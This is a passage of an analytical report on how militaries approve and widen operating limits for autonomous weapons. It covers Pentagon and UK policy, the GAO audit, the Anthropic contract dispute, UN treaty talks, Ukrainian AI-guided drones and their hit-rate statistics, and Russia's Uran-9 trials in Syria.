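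Hegseth also signed a memo on 28 September to speed up the approval of equipment that shoots down or disables drones. It deals with a similar problem, though it is not specifically about autonomous weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that approvers must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. They must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the equipment, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Interim approval sensibly lets a unit use equipment within proven limits while tests and paperwork continue. The rule about refusals should discourage officials from refusing out of habit, but it may also tempt busy ones to approve doubtful systems.

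Congress might put some of the existing rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, which would make the senior review a legal requirement and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own directive. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. The Senate draft would also rely on DOT&E to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

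### What auditors found in ten projects

Rules about widening a limit are of little use if nobody monitors the system afterwards. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions, so not all were autonomous systems.

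Three of the ten officials who answered GAO's survey said they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, though a team that looks properly for risks should find some.

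Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, and the official who directed GAO's review told NPR that they were not binding rules. But for any weapon that needs senior approval, the directive requires monitoring to be in place before fielding. If an official on such a project still does not know by then, the reviewers should refuse approval.

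The Pentagon office that helps projects apply the principles was also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. A council where parts of the department compared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter, but NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October.

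### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, quotes him complaining that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and intend to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January.

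Sources disagree on how much help the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not pass that legislation. In that case, according to the planners' memo, Hegseth could delegate authority he already has.

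The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether the command would approve changes to operating limits. The Senate committee's draft would give a very similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. This could shorten the time between finding and fixing a fault, because the testers and the people buying the system would answer to the same commander. It would also weaken the separation between the people who want a system in service and those who judge whether it is ready. If Congress creates the command, leaving the final test report to an office outside it would be safer.

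### The dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI may also try to set limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology company.

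Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials replied that the law and their own policies already governed such uses, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto military decisions.

Anthropic's objection about weapons resembles a temporary operating limit, since better evidence of reliability could remove it. Its objection to mass surveillance would remain however well the model worked. The company probably knows more than most buyers about how its models fail, but it cannot see the conditions of a particular operation and does not answer to voters. The Pentagon can also buy from a competitor with looser terms.

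The Pentagon was right that its contracts were not the only safeguard, but many of its restrictions on autonomous weapons come from its own policy and go further than the law. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would therefore let it relax them without consulting the supplier. A contract could instead name the tests a model must pass before the restriction on weapons ends, and have someone independent of both sides judge the results.

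### Britain and the United Nations

The Ministry of Defence published Britain's main rules for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout the armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon, from planning into service. They would therefore cover the AI on an unarmed patrol boat, although the American directive would not cover the boat. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee this work across the ministry. Their first report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes governance, training and accountability arrangements that the ministry was still putting in place.

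British policy since 2022 has rejected weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording lets officials decide how much involvement a situation needs. The two policies could easily lead to similar weapons, although the British wording sounds stricter.

A treaty could set limits that no national official may widen. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A cautious navy might put much the same limits on a new armed boat. However, the group's conclusions were not binding,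 and the words "when necessary" left each state to decide when to apply the limits.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that Ukraine, which has good reason to want effective autonomous weapons, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to stop the proposal.

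The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Committee wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Unless governments agree to such rules, each can widen its own limits on targets, duration and area as far as existing law allows.

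## What happens when war shortens the process

Reviews and night trials take months, which a force under attack may not have. American policy allows a waiver for urgent need. Ukraine has gone further, putting partly autonomous drones into combat well before it held a common test for them. Russia also sent an armed ground robot to war early, in a trial in Syria, with a different result.

### The case for fielding sooner

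A force that holds back a useful weapon must keep fighting with what it has, and people may die in the meantime. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees US Air Force purchases of fighters and other advanced aircraft, made a similar argument in an Air Force announcement in April 2026, after operators had flown the YFQ-44A at Edwards. He said that an "85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" is infinitely better than a complete one that never arrives. He also said that working closely with operators lets the Air Force trade operational risk against acquisition risk. Crews accept some extra danger from an unfinished aircraft, and in return the programme is less likely to deliver late or produce the wrong thing.

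Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* reports that Col. Spencer, whose office approves weapons for aircraft to carry, wants to replace some exhaustive flight testing with modelling and comparison with similar cases. He has tried to persuade his staff to accept an 80% solution in some cases instead of always seeking 99.9%.

Helfrich's comparison is a little unfair, because the usual alternative to fielding a system now is fielding the same system later. The percentage also doesn't show which capability falls short. A drone with 85% of its planned range is still useful, since planners know how far it can go, but one that correctly tells friend from enemy 85% of the time is dangerous, and its crew can't predict which flights will go wrong.

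A better argument for speed is that combat reveals things a test range does not. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. In Ukraine, Russian jammers cut the drone's radio link, which ruined its reputation. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in the next model. Skydio says it had warned of the problem, so a better range test could have found it, but nobody ran one before the war.

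Cheap drones also put less at risk. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs about $50 to $100 and fits a small drone. If the module fails, the unit loses a drone that its pilot never expected to get back. This applies only to the unit's own losses, since a cheap drone's warhead does as much harm to a bystander as an expensive one's.

### Guidance after the pilot has chosen

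Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian forces place jammers around valuable vehicles, which cut the radio link within roughly 200 to 300 metres, when the pilot most needs it. Ukrainian companies therefore automated the last part of the flight first.

In The Fourth Law's system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target, such as a truck, in an enlarged part of the picture, and flips a switch. The software draws a square around the truck, one algorithm tracks it, and another flies the drone into it. Because the pilot locks on from outside the jammed zone, losing the link no longer ends the attack. Another common system, VGI-9, still lets the pilot make small corrections if the link survives.

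These weapons are semi-autonomous by the American definition because a person has picked each target. The same function later spread to other drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. LITAVR interceptors, which attack other drones, have had the function since March 2026. Censor.NET's *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* explains that after confirming the target and pressing a button, the operator can still control the thrust and detonate the drone.

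The Fourth Law, a company, told CSIS that it planned to automate drones in five steps, starting with guidance. The second step was dropping a bomb automatically and returning control to the pilot, so that the drone could be reused. The remaining steps were recognising targets, navigating without satellite signals, and taking off and landing unaided. This was a product plan, though it resembles a staged widening of limits. CSIS found no formal national strategy behind the sequence, which had grown out of the market, competition with Russia and shortages of foreign parts.

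### Approval and feedback

When CSIS did its research, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon. The main official step was codification, which registers a product in line with NATO standards so that the armed forces can adopt and buy it. The military approved 140 types of uncrewed aircraft in the first nine months of 2024. It also began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions that year, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones Ukraine produced. Codification approves a product, but Ukraine does not appear to have published a rule on what evidence is needed before that product may take over another decision from its pilot.

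Ukrainian units were already using more than 70 models of AI-assisted systems by September 2026, when the Ministry of Defence and Brave1, a government body that supports defence companies, tested guidance modules from seven makers under a single scenario. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for purchase. According to LB.ua (2026), Brave1 called it the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario.

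Three attempts per module is a small sample. A module that hits with probability *p* passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so one that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The seven results together are more informative. If all the modules were equally good, six passes would be typical of a hit rate of about 75%, while a hit rate of 50% would produce six or more passes only about 6% of the time. The trial is therefore fair evidence that the technology works on a range against one kind of target, but weak evidence about any particular maker. The published accounts mention no jamming, decoys, or civilian or friendly vehicles.

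Feedback from units came faster than approval. ZIR, another maker of guidance modules, collects problems from new pilots and works with drone schools. The Ministry of Defence lets vetted companies train their software on selected combat footage without taking the data away, and keeps separate images, including tanks under netting or in bushes, to check the results. When a new kind of Russian drone appears, the team behind a network of listening posts needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates every post remotely.

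Funding depends on the same data. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that 80% of resources go to solutions that battlefield data have shown to be effective and 20% to new technology, according to Odessa Journal's *A new type of FPV drone has been tested in Ukraine*. This creates a strong incentive to improve what the data record, which is mostly hits. A drone that loses its link just before impact stops sending video, so the flights that depend most on the software leave the poorest record unless another drone is watching.

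### What the hit rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. These figures come from interviews, some with people who sell the guidance modules, and not from a controlled comparison. A hit within a "reasonable radius" counts as a success, so a successful attack may hit a tank without destroying it.

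The gain depends a good deal on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. For those pilots, the module would roughly double the success rate. Its main value may be that it lets beginners fight almost as well as experts, after training that can take less than a day. But a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on rough ground poorly.

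In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the number of successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026. This increase does not show whether the success rate improved, because the number would also rise tenfold if units flew ten times as many guided drones at the same success rate. In that case, if the share of strikes on the wrong target also stayed the same, the number of those strikes would have risen tenfold too.

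There seems to be no public Ukrainian figure for how often drones hit the wrong target. The software could have made such errors rarer, because a drone that keeps its lock is less likely to crash into something else when a jammer cuts the link. It could also have made them more common by allowing attacks where pilots see less. Friendly troops are in some danger too. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says Ukraine's own jamming often disrupts its drones, and CSIS does not say how often a disrupted drone has hit its own side.

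This gap weakens the case for speed. If a brigade loses ten soldiers a month because of jamming, and guided drones would have saved them, a three-month trial means 30 more deaths. The brigade should then have the drones at once unless their untested faults would kill about as many people. An army can estimate the deaths from delay using its casualty reports, but without a count of mistaken strikes it can only guess how many people the faults would kill. Some of those people would be civilians who never agreed to the tradeoff.

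### From a chosen vehicle to a chosen area

Although formal testing was short, the software's narrow function acted as a limit. The pilot chose the target, so the software could not search for one, and it controlled only the last part of the flight.

But the limit loosened as the cameras and software improved. CSIS says that recognition range grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone that locks on at 300 metres flies alone for about 11 seconds. At two kilometres it flies alone for 72 seconds, long enough for a car a kilometre away to reach the target at 50 km/h. The pilot chooses the truck either way, but at the longer range the scene at impact may be quite different from the one the pilot approved.

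A larger change came with "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) summarises the ministry's description of how they work. An operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated square on the map. The onboard computer then navigates by comparing the ground with satellite images, recognises military equipment, marks a target and puts the drone into a dive. The ministry says the software can distinguish real vehicles from decoys by shape, surface and heat. Russian troops have begun painting vehicles with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the software.

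If no operator has to confirm the marked target, this is an autonomous weapon system. The ministry maintains that a human decides on every strike, but that could mean either confirming the vehicle or only picking the square. UNIAN reported in August that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, had told Business Insider that all the systems now in use still largely have a human in the loop. One middle-strike drone, the Hornet, is linked to its operator by satellite, although a steep dive can break the link. Many operators probably still choose the vehicle, but the public accounts do not establish that all of them do.

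The move to supply roads also brought the drones closer to civilians. Few remain in the strip where FPV drones attack armoured vehicles, but people still live and drive in the towns behind it. ZIR's software has categories for civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, which is sensible because armies use civilian vehicles, but a van's shape does not show whether it carries ammunition or a family. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians, and he preferred that an operator first guide the drone to the target's area.

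This matters less where the area holds almost nothing except targets, such as a row of parked bombers. In June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases and reported hitting 41 aircraft. It said some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed themselves when they detected a target.

In July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian investigators concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone towards the station and that it had then selected its own target, probably the propane tanks. They found a small commercial computer in the wreckage but no communication antenna. The investigators belong to one side of the war and had to infer the drone's behaviour from debris. If they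 are right, the software may have worked as its makers intended, and a better hit rate would not have prevented the deaths.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. An operator drives and fires it by radio, so it was not an autonomous system when Russia took it to Syria, though its designers hoped to make it more independent. In April 2018, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results to a conference in St Petersburg. Two accounts in English, Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, list these faults:

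| Part | Fault reported from Syria |
|---|---|
| Radio control | A range of 300–500 metres among low buildings, against an intended 3 kilometres; 17 losses of control of up to a minute and two of up to an hour and a half |
| Sensors | No identification of targets beyond 2 kilometres; one optical device missed enemy sights and gave many false signals |
| Cannon | Six delays and one complete failure; no firing on the move, because neither the gun nor the sights were stabilised |
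| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs |

Some of this was visible beforehand. Bendett points out that in an earlier test video the vehicle fired its machine guns while moving but its cannon only when stationary. The range in the video was a large open field with few obstacles to block a radio link. A week in a built-up training area in Russia would probably have revealed the communications problem without putting anyone near an armed vehicle that had stopped responding to its operator.

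Anisimov thought such vehicles would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he recommended using them against stationary fortified positions, preferably from a fixed place and for a single mission, with repair crews close by. He also said the vehicles should always accompany other troops, because a breakdown could otherwise ruin the mission. These recommendations amount to operating limits, similar to the sandbags that American commanders had put around SWORDS. His forecast now looks too pessimistic. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, although people controlled the machines remotely.

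What Russia did with his advice is less clear. Military Periscope (2019) reported that in January 2019, nine months after the conference, the head of the manufacturer said the military had accepted the Uran-9 into service and the first batch was nearly complete. By April 2021 Russia had formed a unit to operate it, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army* (2021). Engineers may have repaired the worst faults by then, but neither report says so. Accounts of its later use conflict. One article from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media said the vehicle broke down before it saw combat, while the same outlet's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20 Types of Ground Robots* relays a research centre's claim in May 2026 that it is now in use at the front.

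### Why the results differed

The Ukrainian companies automated one short part of a flight that pilots were already making, using a drone that already worked. When the guidance failed, the makers could isolate the cause fairly easily and, with thousands of flights, soon try again. The Uran-9 needed its radio, sights, gun and tracks to work together in a city, and Russia had only a few vehicles to learn from. Ukraine also needed the guidance urgently because jamming was defeating most of its drone attacks. No public evidence suggests that Russian troops in Syria depended on the Uran-9.

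Neither Syria nor Ukraine clearly shows the effect of shortening the process. The early trials in Syria could be called a success, because a small number of vehicles exposed serious faults before Russia bought many. But Russia accepted the vehicle so soon afterward that it is doubtful anyone acted on the combat data. In Ukraine, failures that wasted drones got prompt attention because pilots complained about them, but people hit by mistake behind Russian lines have no comparable way to report a fault to the manufacturer.

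### One narrow task, sooner

Supporters of limits can reply that a force can still certify a system task by task, on a shorter schedule, and field it early for one task. Final guidance, for example, helped pilots where jamming was worst and left them the decision that software was least ready to make. Anisimov's advice would have given Russia a similarly limited system, a slow and unreliable gun carrier that could still be worth sending against a bunker.

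The reply fails when the urgent need is for a task the system has not been proven to do. If a drone has to find a convoy beyond the range of any dependable link, permission to strike only vehicles that a pilot has picked does not help. The fifth step in The Fourth Law's plan has the same problem. Sentry drones would wait in front of a trench, detect incoming FPV drones, and take off to ram them or explode nearby. Soldiers under attack would have perhaps a few seconds to approve each interception, so the sentry itself has to tell an enemy drone from a Ukrainian one coming home. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 1991 when they turned on automatic mode against Scuds.

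A commander can still limit the conditions in which a system performs its task. The sentries could cover one trench for one hour, at a height that friendly pilots know to avoid, with only a few active at once. Their mistakes will usually destroy only a cheap drone, so a brigade could reasonably accept a high error rate. Setting limits on a supply road is much harder. The commander can choose a stretch with little civilian traffic and a time of day when most vehicles are military, but cannot warn drivers in occupied territory to stay away without also warning the convoy.

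Ukraine could also get evidence quickly by having the software mark targets on flights where the link holds, while pilots still choose targets independently. With so many flights, a unit might collect 300 comparisons in a few weeks. If the software wrongly marked no civilian or friendly vehicles in those comparisons, that would support an upper bound of 1% on the rate of such errors. That record would leave out the flights on which jamming cuts the link, which are the ones where the army most wants the software.
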